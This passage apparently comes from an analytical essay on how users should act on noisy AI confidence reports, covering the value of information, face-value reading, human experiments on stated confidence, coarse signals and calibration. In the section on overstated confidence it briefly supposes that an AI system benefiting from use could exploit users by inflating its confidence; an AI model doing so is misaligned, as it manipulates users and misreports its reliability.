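The flat stretch of the bridge example is an instance of a general result. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, state the theorem for a finite number of possible states and signals. A number θ stands for the amount of information, and at θ = 0 the signal is useless. The theorem needs two conditions:

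- The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly with θ at θ = 0.
- As θ falls to 0, the best decision after every signal approaches one and the same decision.

At θ = 0 the decision-maker takes the same action after every signal. A slight increase in θ moves some probability from one signal to another, but the probabilities still add up to one, so the average payoff doesn't change if the action stays the same. Adjusting the action to the signal improves the payoff only by an amount of smaller order than the increase in θ.

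If the first bit of information is worth nothing and a large amount is worth something, the marginal value must rise somewhere in between. Economists call this a nonconcavity, because a concave curve would show diminishing returns throughout. People therefore won't buy information in small quantities. As its price falls, their demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount.

Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, which is the setting of a report with normal noise. In one of their examples, the state and the signal are both normal, and information is measured by the correlation between them. A report of the local error has this form once the report and the error are in standard units. The welfare formula gives the same result, since the marginal value of correlation is (ω/q)φ(d/ρ), which goes to zero with ρ whenever d is positive.

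The second condition fails for an indifferent user. However weak the report, it is best to use the AI when the reported value is low and to decline when it is high, so the decisions don't converge as the information vanishes. The marginal value of correlation is therefore 0.399 ω/q starting from zero correlation. Chade and Schlee give a similar example, in which someone is indifferent between two actions and the value of information rises in a straight line from zero. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) also treats indifference as an exception that shouldn't be expected often in real life.

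The second condition can also fail for someone who isn't indifferent. A signal that occurs only in one state reveals that state with certainty, even when the signal is extremely rare. The best decision after this signal is the one that suits that state, and it doesn't move towards the decision after the other signals as the information vanishes. In another of Chade and Schlee's examples, more information makes such a signal more likely, and the marginal value of information is positive from the start.

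In the bridge example, suppose an indicator identifies the span correctly on a third of all tasks and stays blank on the rest. The user relies on the AI only when the indicator shows "short", which earns a third of the full gain, or 0.044 per task. Now suppose the indicator shows a random guess instead of staying blank. It is then right on two thirds of all tasks, but by the table it is worth nothing. The second indicator is a garbling of the first. Its guesses add no information and make it impossible to recognise the reliable readings.

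#### Conditions on the information and on the user

Chade and Schlee's second condition depends on both the user and the signal. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007), by Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte, gives one that depends only on the signal. It uses the average distance the signal moves beliefs, divided by the amount of information. If this ratio goes to zero as the amount of information does, the marginal value of information starts at zero for every decision-maker. If it doesn't, then under general assumptions the marginal value starts above zero for some decision.

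A normal report measured by its correlation doesn't meet this condition, because it moves the expected error by about 0.8ρω on average, in proportion to ρ. That movement has immediate value for an indifferent user. It has none for a user with a clear default, and explaining why also requires looking at the decision.

*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of decision-maker. A confident one has a single best action that stays best after a small change in beliefs, an undecided one is indifferent between actions, and a flexible one adjusts the action gradually as beliefs change. In the paper's example, a person deciding how much insurance to buy learns that the probability of a loss is higher or lower than expected by a small amount ε. Someone well below the point of buying any insurance gains nothing from this news. Someone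 on the brink of buying gains in proportion to ε, and someone already insured, who can adjust the amount of cover, gains in proportion to ε².

The user of an AI output has only two options, so they are either confident or undecided. (A user who could vary how thoroughly to check each output would be closer to the flexible case.) De Lara and Gossner find that the value of a signal to a confident decision-maker depends on whether it can move beliefs out of the range in which the default is best. They compare two ways of learning for a short time. One is to watch a quantity that drifts at an unknown rate while fluctuating randomly and continuously. This shifts beliefs only slightly, so the marginal value of the first moments is zero for a confident decision-maker and infinite for an undecided one. The other is to wait for a rare event that is more frequent in one state than in the other. Waiting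 usually shifts beliefs very little, but the event itself can shift them a lot. If it shifts them enough to reverse the decision, even a confident decision-maker gains from the first moment.

A report with normal noise resembles the first of these. A rare warning that is nearly always right, such as a failed check of a calculation, resembles the second and can help a user with a firm default.

#### Measuring information differently

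Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that the marginal value of information depends on how one measures its quantity. With normal noise, the obvious alternative to correlation is precision, 1/τ², which adds up across independent reports. For someone who estimates a number and loses the square of the error, a signal is worth ω²r, which is ρ² times a constant. This value is flat at first as correlation increases from zero, but it rises immediately as precision does, with diminishing returns throughout. Chade and Schlee note that several well-known models avoid the nonconcavity by counting observations in this way, though they also construct a decision problem in which the value of normal observations has increasing returns throughout.

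For a user with a clear default and only two options, the gain is still so small at low precision that its curve starts with zero slope when plotted against precision. The gain can't exceed that of calibrated deferral, so returns must eventually diminish, which makes the curve S-shaped. At d = 1, each additional unit of precision adds more than the one before until r reaches 1/3, and less after that. In the paint example, a report with τ = 3 has a precision of 1/9 and gives the user with a tolerance of 4 only 2.4% of the full gain. Doubling the precision by reducing τ to 2.12 gives 11.7%, so the second ninth adds about four times as much as the first.

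Someone with a limited budget for improving reports may therefore do best to spend it unevenly. If a firm has two equally common kinds of task like this one, putting both ninths into one kind yields 5.9% of the full gain over all tasks, compared with 2.4% if it puts one into each. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, describe the same effect in measuring alternatives to find the best one. When many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure all of them equally.

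Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, goes further and changes both the measure of information and the choice of signal. He measures information by how far beliefs move on average, using a strictly convex distance such as the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Many signals contain the same amount of information by this measure, and he assumes that the decision-maker gets the one that is best for the decision. The value of information is then concave in its amount, and the first units of information have a positive marginal value.

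His proof relies on mixing signals. A device that provides one signal half the time and another signal the other half uses the average of their information budgets and achieves the average of their values, so the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. In particular, a device that provides a valuable signal on some tasks and nothing on the others achieves a proportional share of the full value, however few those tasks are, as the partly blank indicator does on the bridge. Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the decision-maker gets the least useful signal with a given amount of information. When the number of actions is finite, the marginal value of information at zero is then almost always zero.

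Radner and Stiglitz's result applies to the user of a noisy confidence report, who has to accept roughly the same noise on every task. A weak report has practically no value to this user unless they are close to indifferent between relying on the output and not relying on it. Whitmeyer's reply applies to whoever designs the report. A developer who can make only a few reports informative should make those few reliable enough to change a decision, and let the user see which ones they are.

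### Gans's distribution of errors

In Gans's model, the standard deviation of the local error is 0.89 times its mean, so the normal formula would use ω/q = 0.89/R and d = |R − 1|/0.89. But the errors in his model are never negative and have a long upper tail, so they aren't normal. Lee and colleagues warn that results from the normal formula can mislead when normality fails. In medical trials, they can appeal to the central limit theorem because averages over many patients are close to normal, but that argument doesn't apply to the error on a single task.

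The density of errors in his model does have a closed form. If v is the error as a multiple of the mean, the density follows from his assumptions about the gaps as

f(v) = (4v/9) e^(−2v/3) [K₀(2v/3) + K₁(2v/3)],

with the same Bessel functions as in his formula for the cost of blindness. Without noise, that is enough to calculate welfare exactly. With normal noise, the remaining steps require numerical integration. For each report, one averages the possible errors, weighted by how common they are and how likely they are to produce that report. One then searches for the report at which this average equals the tolerance, and adds up the payoffs on all tasks with lower reports. The table compares the results at r = 0.5 with those of the normal formula.

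| R | Full gain, Gans | Full gain, normal formula | Share kept at r = 0.5, Gans | Share kept at r = 0.5, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 16% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 70% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 59% | 26% |

The normal formula is a very good approximation at R = 1. At other values of R, it treats lenient and strict users alike, although they fare very differently in Gans's model.

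A user with R = 0.5 wants to find the tasks with errors below half the mean. These errors all lie between 0 and 0.5, a range narrower than the standard deviation of the noise, so the user can hardly distinguish these tasks from ordinary ones by their reports. The user should accept only outputs with reports below about −0.2, and so use the AI on about one task in six. If the user could see the true error, they would use the AI on more than one in three.

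A user with R = 2 wants to avoid the tasks with errors above twice the mean. Some of these errors are four or five times the mean. They reduce welfare the most, and the report usually flags them despite the noise. Even a fairly noisy report therefore gives this user more than half of the gain from a noise-free one, although that gain is small.

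## Users who take the report at face value

The welfare figures so far assume a user who corrects the report for noise. A face-value user relies on the output whenever the uncorrected report S is at most the tolerance q. When noise dominates the report, S falls below q about half the time whatever the true error is, so this user relies on the output effectively at random rather than returning to blind adoption. The report starts to do harm at much lower noise levels.

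### What it costs to skip the correction

The paint buyer with a tolerance of 4 accepts errors up to one standard deviation (1.5) above the AI's mean error, so d = 1. The table gives average payoffs in units of ω/q, and one unit is worth €7.50 to this buyer. Blind adoption, the best choice without a report, pays 1.000.

| Noise τ as a multiple of ω | Payoff, correcting user | Payoff, face-value user | Tasks used, correcting user | Tasks used, face-value user |
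|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.083 | 1.083 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.059 | 1.054 | 87% | 81% |
| 1 | 1.025 | 0.980 | 92% | 76% |
| 2 | 1.002 | 0.834 | 99% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.690 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.500 | 100% | 50% |

When the noise is as large as the real variation in errors, the face-value user's payoff is 0.980, which is less than the payoff from blind adoption. The correct cutoff rises with the noise, but this user's cutoff stays at q, so the user rejects more good outputs as the noise grows. The report leaves the user worse off than blind adoption once τ passes about 0.88ω, where the report's correlation with the true error is 0.75. A perfect report adds only 0.083 to the payoff from blind adoption, while a very noisy one can reduce it by up to 0.5.

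That limit is half the payoff of blind adoption because the user relies on a random half of all outputs. The same holds for any distribution of errors if the noise is symmetric around zero. In Gans's model at R = 2, a face-value user's payoff falls from 0.55 with perfect information to 0.25 in the limit, while blind adoption would yield 0.50. At R = 0.5, where the best blind choice is to decline everything, the face-value user's payoff falls to −0.5.

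The welfare formula needs only one change for this user. Reports have a standard deviation of ω/ρ, so the tolerance lies ρd standard deviations from their mean, while the correct cutoff lies d/ρ away. Compared with the best blind choice, the face-value user gains

(ω/q) · [ρφ(ρd) − d(1 − Φ(ρd))].

Replacing ρd with d/ρ gives the correcting user's gain. The face-value user's gain turns negative at τ = 1.66ω when d = 0.5, and at only τ = 0.47ω when d = 2. Taking the report at face value is therefore most likely to harm users with a clear default. It does not harm an indifferent user, because the correct cutoff equals q at every noise level.

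The formula also covers users whose default is to decline, but they can lose far more money. For the buyer with a tolerance of 1, ω/q is worth €30. With τ = 1.5, following the report costs this buyer €0.60 per room compared with always calculating by hand, and the loss approaches €15 as the noise grows.

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into the value of the information under optimal use and a penalty for the way people actually use it. For the first buyer at τ = ω, the value is 0.025 and the penalty is 0.045, so an informative report leaves the buyer worse off. At τ = 0.5ω, the penalty is about 0.006. The penalty grows quickly with τ because the distance between the two cutoffs is proportional to τ², and the loss from a misplaced cutoff rises roughly with the square of that distance.

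### Why accepted outputs are worse than they look

Even if noise averages zero over all tasks, it makes the reports too low on average over the tasks that a user accepts. Noise is usually part of why a report is low, so a user who selects low reports also selects understated errors. In auctions, this selection effect is called the winner's curse, because the highest bid often comes from the person who has overestimated the value the most.

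With τ = 1.5, the buyer with a tolerance of 4 accepts 76% of outputs. The accepted outputs have an average reported error of 1.63 but an average true error of 2.07. The rejected outputs have an average reported error of 5.25 but an average true error of only 3.87. Because 3.87 is below the tolerance, the buyer loses money by following the report instead of accepting every output.

The buyer with a tolerance of 1 has the opposite problem. This buyer accepts the 24% of outputs whose reported error is within that tolerance, but the report understates the errors of these outputs by an average of 1.37. Their true errors average 1.13, so the accepted outputs as a group aren't worth using.

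The report is accurate on average over all tasks because its overstatements and understatements cancel out. Among accepted outputs, however, errors are larger than reported. Users who see only the errors in accepted outputs may conclude that the AI system is overconfident, although the same gap appears even when the report is unbiased.

### How people act on stated confidence

For questions with right and wrong answers, a face-value user takes a stated confidence of 80% to mean a 20% chance of error. People come close to this when the stated confidence is high. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 online participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only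 useful clue.

Li and Steyvers used a statistical model to estimate how participants interpreted the AI's stated confidence before they had any experience with it. At the model's average values, participants took a stated 90% to mean an 89% chance of being right, 50% to mean 65%, and 10% to mean 29%. Individuals varied a lot, but on average they took high confidence almost literally and assumed the AI was more likely to be right than it stated when its confidence was low.

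Most people also fail to notice when the confidence is systematically wrong. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in a photo from three options. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

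| Average stated confidence | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | no mismatch |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Shifting the reported confidence by ten points in either direction removed around two fifths of the benefit. Participants followed more wrong advice when the confidence was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low. Trust in the AI hardly differed between the groups.

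People follow confidence labels even when the labels are almost unrelated to accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and scripted advice that was right half the time. In 15 of the puzzles, the advice was labelled as high or low confidence. The label matched the advice in 8 of these, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. It was misleading in the other 7. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it misled.

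Misleading labels led people both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds that people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice with the odds that they resisted it. This ratio was 0.14 when labels fitted and 0.46 when they misled. The corresponding ratio for rejecting correct advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the effect. Even so, people evidently couldn't tell from the advice itself which labels to ignore.

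### Whether feedback and warnings help

Li and colleagues repeated their photo experiment with another 126 people, this time telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and giving feedback after each practice task and at the end of practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, compared with just over a quarter in the original experiment, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. The best response to a known ten-point exaggeration would have been to subtract ten points from the AI's stated confidence. Instead, the warning lowered participants' trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence scores, so they followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice.

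Longer practice can be much more effective. In the dot experiment, participants learned after each of 50 rounds whether the AI had been right. Depending on their group, they saw confidence that was centred correctly, too high, too low or reversed (high confidence indicated a wrong answer).

| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
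| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw inflated confidence accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. They had learned to require more than 50% confidence before believing the AI, though the best threshold was 75%. Of the participants who saw reversed confidence, 44% never learned to use it well, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

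These conditions were unusually good for learning. The confidence separated right from wrong answers so clearly that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly, and every judgement received immediate feedback. When a report is noisier, each outcome is less informative about how to read it, so a user needs many more outcomes to find the right cutoff. Someone who declines an output may also never find out whether it was right.

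People learn slowly about how reliable an AI system is, too. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept an AI's output or act on their own. The tasks were correcting grammar, planning trips and answering questions about images, and the AI's accuracy was fixed for each task. Participants changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs between tasks, so that for every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

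A user who carries over the mean error from another kind of task in this way will also put the cutoff in the wrong place. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, reports an experiment with 577 people in which errors were induced in 10%, 30% or 50% of AI-generated diagrams. People used the AI less when they had seen more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

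Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's stated confidence. An overconfident AI may therefore lead users to overrate their outside option, which lowers the tolerance they think they have.

### When overstated confidence helps

A 2022 experiment by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou seemed to show that developers should exaggerate an AI's confidence. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes how groups of 50 people answered four kinds of questions, such as the period of a painting or the city of a landmark. They then saw an AI's advice and could revise their answers. For about half of the participants, the researchers overstated the AI's confidence, for example by raising 70% to 80%. This improved accuracy by about 2 to 6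 percentage points. The AI was better than the participants at these tasks, but they tended to ignore its advice when its stated confidence was only 60% or 70%.

In the noisy-report model, a face-value user whose best default is to use the AI has a cutoff that is too low, and understating every error has the same effect as raising it. For the buyer with a tolerance of 4 and noise of 1.5, subtracting 1.5 from every report raises the average payoff from €7.35 to €7.69, the same as the correcting user earns. For the buyer with a tolerance of 1, the same subtraction increases the loss from €0.60 to €6.54 per room, because this buyer was already accepting too much. Exaggerating confidence therefore helps face-value users only if they should be relying on the AI more than they do, and a system that benefits from being used could exploit this.

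Later experiments give less support for exaggerating confidence. Li and colleagues found that both inflated and deflated confidence reduced the benefit of the AI. Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may be a useful nudge in simple settings, but warn that it can lead to worse decisions when users cannot see that the AI's confidence does not match its accuracy.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a card game in which 703 participants stated how sure they were that a hidden card was red, saw the AI's estimate, and revised their own before guessing. The AI was more useful when its confidence was better aligned with the participants' confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently.

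Understated confidence can also help people with a different task, calibrating their own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. During practice they saw predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, accompanied by overly cautious probabilities, well-calibrated probabilities or no probabilities. They then judged new images without the AI. Only the group that had seen cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. These participants had learned to make less extreme judgments, but their accuracy improved no more than that of the other groups. Because they made the later judgments without the AI, the experiment doesn't show whether cautious reports help people decide when to accept an output.

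### Fewer and coarser levels

A designer can also correct the cutoff without changing the numbers. Suppose the paint app shows a green light when the reported error is at most 5.5 and a red light otherwise. A buyer with a tolerance of 4 who follows the light makes the same decisions as the correcting user and earns €7.69. The light is a garbling of the report, so it can't help someone who already corrects for noise, but it helps the face-value user by hiding differences that this user would misread.

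Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. Participants approved or denied simplified versions of real loan applications and received a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some had no AI, and others saw its estimated probability as a number. Three further groups saw only whether the estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The theory predicted that the 50% threshold would work best, because a rational person with only the AI's estimate would switch from denial to approval at that point.

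The group with the 50% threshold was the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over the group that saw the full number and 6 points over the group without AI. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the full-number group and ideal use, which left the threshold group about 6 points short of ideal. The threshold group also decided about 7% faster than the full-number group. In a separate choice, more than half of the participants preferred a two-level signal or no AI to the full number.

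Dreyfuss and Hoong's explanation doesn't require everyone to make the same mistake. If a biased person and a rational one would act differently on a score, the designer can merge it with scores on which they would act alike. For example, an overly cautious lender would reject an applicant whose score is just above the threshold, but approves the applicant when told only that they are in the better group.

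The threshold has to match the stakes, however. In the experiment, every correct decision earned the same bonus, so one threshold suited everyone. The buyer with a tolerance of 1 would lose about €24.50 per room by following the paint app's light. People's biases also differ. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting a threshold for each specialist would change it for about 45% of them and add 2.5 percentage points to accuracy, though this is their model's prediction from past decisions.

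More detailed confidence reports don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Depending on their group, people saw no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading for each word.

Word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to check the answer on the web or through the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores differed in how they were produced as well as in their level of detail, so the effects may not be due to detail alone.

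### Over-reliance, under-reliance and inconsistent reading

A person over-relies on an AI if they follow it more often than a rational user with the same information would, and under-relies if they follow it less often. Taking a report at face value can lead to either. With noise of 1.5, the buyer with a tolerance of 4 uses 76% of outputs when 92% would be best, and the buyer with a tolerance of 1 uses 24% when 8% would be best. Advising both buyers to trust the AI more, or both to trust it less, would help one and harm the other.

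Inconsistent reading is a different problem, because the user may follow the AI about as often as they should but on the wrong tasks. Inconsistency is especially likely when systems express confidence in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that people vary widely in how they interpret the same verbal descriptions of risk. In a 1982 survey, one of several combined in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of the readings of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. Numbers don't remove the ambiguity entirely. Fregosi and colleagues point out that some studies treat 75% confidence as high and others as medium.

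Someone who always reads "likely" as 60%, or always as 80%, has a stable bias that experience could correct. But if the same person reads it as 60% today and 80% tomorrow, their reading adds noise. An independent reading error with standard deviation κ raises the total noise from τ to √(τ² + κ²).

Suppose τ and κ are both 1.5 for the buyer with a tolerance of 4. The signal share then falls from a half to a third. If the buyer corrects for the total noise, the gain from the report drops from €0.19 to €0.07 per room. If the buyer takes the reading at face value, the average payoff drops from €7.35 to €6.85, compared with €7.50 for blind adoption. A more accurate report can't remove the noise from κ, but a clearer display might.

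### Separating a poor signal from poor use

Many experiments count how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. These counts are a poor guide to how well people decide. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and nothing indicates which of them is right on a given question, the person should always follow the AI. Every mistake the person makes will then be a case of accepting wrong advice, even though following the AI was the best choice.

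Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker instead. The experimenter records each participant's own answer before showing the AI's advice. From these answers, the advice and the truth, it is possible to calculate three payoffs to set beside the one that participants actually achieve:

- The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better.
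- The benchmark is the highest expected payoff achievable with the information that participants see.
- The restricted benchmark is the highest payoff for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as participants do, but on the best tasks for it.

If the benchmark is barely above the baseline, the signal is poor, and using it better would help little. If participants fall well short of the benchmark, they use the signal poorly. The restricted benchmark divides this shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong tasks.

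The same calculation works for the choice between an AI output and the outside option, as the table shows for the buyer with a tolerance of 4 and noise of 1.5. Knowing the true error would gain this buyer €0.62, but the noise in the report removes €0.44 of that before the buyer acts.

| | Takes the report at face value | Also reads it inconsistently (κ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | €7.50 | €7.50 |
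| Benchmark | €7.69 | €7.69 |
| Actual payoff | €7.35 | €6.85 |
| Loss from using the AI too rarely | €0.34 | €0.51 |
| Loss from using it on the wrong tasks | €0 | €0.33 |

The face-value user ranks the outputs correctly but uses the wrong threshold for relying on them. A different threshold would recover the whole €0.34 this user loses. It wouldn't recover the €0.33 the inconsistent reader loses, because that reader gets the order of the outputs wrong.

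A simpler test applies a fixed rule to the same signal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 people solve visual puzzles with an AI that was right on 60% of them. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer got 60.5% right. A rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer, would have got 69.5% right. The signal could therefore have supported better decisions than people made with it, though Cohen and colleagues evaluated the rule after the fact on the same small group's answers.

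On logic questions from a law school admission test, participants who saw such probabilities got 47% right. They would have got 60% right by always following the AI. They accepted only 55% of its correct answers, so under-reliance explains much of the shortfall.

Sometimes the confidence report itself carries little information. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 human experts worked with 16 AI agents. The experts failed to use a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities and followed a misleading one in 1.5%. But when an expert and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance at predicting whether the AI was right. The experts needed the report most in these cases, and even a perfect reader could have learned very little from it.

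## Why a calibrated report can still be of little use

Developers can correct a confidence report for noise so that users don't have to. A report is calibrated if the AI system is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Users can take a calibrated report literally and still put the cutoff in the right place. Calibration prevents the losses that come from taking an uncorrected report at face value, but it doesn't guarantee a gain, because even a perfectly calibrated report may not separate good outputs from bad ones at all.

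### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Gans calls a user calibrated if they see the true local error V of each output. Statistical calibration is a much weaker condition because it concerns only averages. It requires that one in five answers with a stated confidence of 80% be wrong, but some of those answers may have a 1% chance of error and others a 60% chance.

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) describe a weather forecaster who gives the long-run share of rainy days as the chance of rain every day. This forecaster is well calibrated "but clearly useless". The same is true of an AI system that is right on 70% of questions and always states a confidence of 70%. Its reports don't help users tell which answers are right, so users accept either every answer or none, and do exactly as well as they would by making the best choice without seeing the confidence reports.

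The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, doesn't detect this problem. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps. The constant report of 70% gets a perfect score of zero. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the stated confidence of language models, therefore also reports AUROC, the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. A constant report has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

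DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters by what they call refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if the second's forecasts are a garbling of the first's. A forecaster who always gives the same probability is the least refined, and one who states only 0% or 100% and is always right is the most refined.

A report can also be fully informative but badly calibrated. If someone averages the constant 70% with the forecasts of an all-knowing forecaster, every right answer gets 85% and every wrong one gets 35%. The average separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it is miscalibrated because answers given 85% are right every time and those given 35% are never right.

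### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In a group of answers with stated confidence c, of which a share p is right, the average squared difference is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Averaging this over all groups gives

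Brier score = base uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

The base uncertainty is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall share of right answers. Resolution is the variance of p across groups, so it measures how far the report separates better answers from worse ones. The calibration error is the average of (c − p)². Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score can be split in the same way. A score is strictly proper if forecasters can optimise it only by stating the probabilities they believe.

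Suppose that half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and that the AI answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.7, so the base uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A user with a tolerance of q = 0.25 accepts at most a 25% chance of error. For this user, relying on the AI has an expected value of 0.6 on an easy question and −1 on a hard one. The table compares three reports.

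| Stated confidence (easy, hard) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Payoff at face value | Payoff with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100%, 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The third report has the worst Brier score, but it contains the same information as the second. A user who takes it at face value accepts every answer and loses 0.20 per question. A user who has learned that "80%" means 50% declines the answers to hard questions and earns 0.30. The constant report does not become useful with experience.

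A user who sees the true local error also earns 0.30 here, since 90% and 50% are the true chances. The remaining Brier score of 0.17 comes from chance in the outcomes. Chance also limits the second and third reports to an AUROC of 0.74, the same as a perfect report of V would have on these questions. Someone who knew which individual answers were right would earn 0.70.

### What recalibration can and cannot do

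A developer recalibrates a report by replacing each stated confidence with the share of past outputs at that confidence that were right. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) that a user who then applies the ordinary cutoff makes the best decisions possible from the report alone. If the share of right answers never falls as stated confidence rises, the user can make equally good decisions by moving the cutoff on the original report instead.

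Miscalibration does harm only when it leads to the wrong decision. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 85% of the time, a user who needs them to be right at least 75% of the time loses nothing, because relying on them is the right decision at either figure. When the decision is wrong, the loss is proportional to the difference between how often the answers are right and how often the user needs them to be.

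For a report of the form S = V + noise, recalibration replaces S with the expected error E[V | S], which pulls the report towards the average. The mean squared difference between the original report and the true error is τ². In the normal case, a fraction 1 − r of this is calibration error, which recalibration removes. The remaining fraction, r, comes from information that the noise has destroyed.

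In the paint example with τ = 1.5, recalibration halves the mean squared difference, from 2.25 to 1.125. The buyer with a tolerance of 4 then earns €7.69, as much as the correcting user, but would earn €8.12 by seeing the true error. With τ = 4.5, recalibration cuts the mean squared difference by 90%, from 20.25 to 2.025. But the variance of the true error between tasks is only 2.25, so the recalibrated report is hardly better than a constant.

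*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the expected loss of a forecast into miscalibration, information lost between the inputs and the score, and uncertainty that remains even with all the inputs. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration. Reducing the information loss requires a different score, and reducing the remaining uncertainty requires richer inputs or better data. In the paper's example, half the inputs have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and the other half have a 10% chance. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the two groups, and this information loss accounts for 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25.

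#### When recalibration seems to add information

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports a case in which recalibration appears to do far more. Khan and Misri tested Laya, a model that chooses among options set by the caller, such as categories for a support ticket, on 1,065 synthetic items with AI-generated labels. Laya's confidence was 22 points too high on questions with about a dozen options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled when combined, so the expected calibration error was 0.073 overall but averaged 0.143 across types of question.

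When the target was 10% wrong answers, a single cutoff on the original confidences let the model answer only 6.9% of items. After separate recalibration for each question type, it answered 46.3%. But separate cutoffs for each question type on the original confidences achieved 45.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from taking the question type into account, which was already available information.

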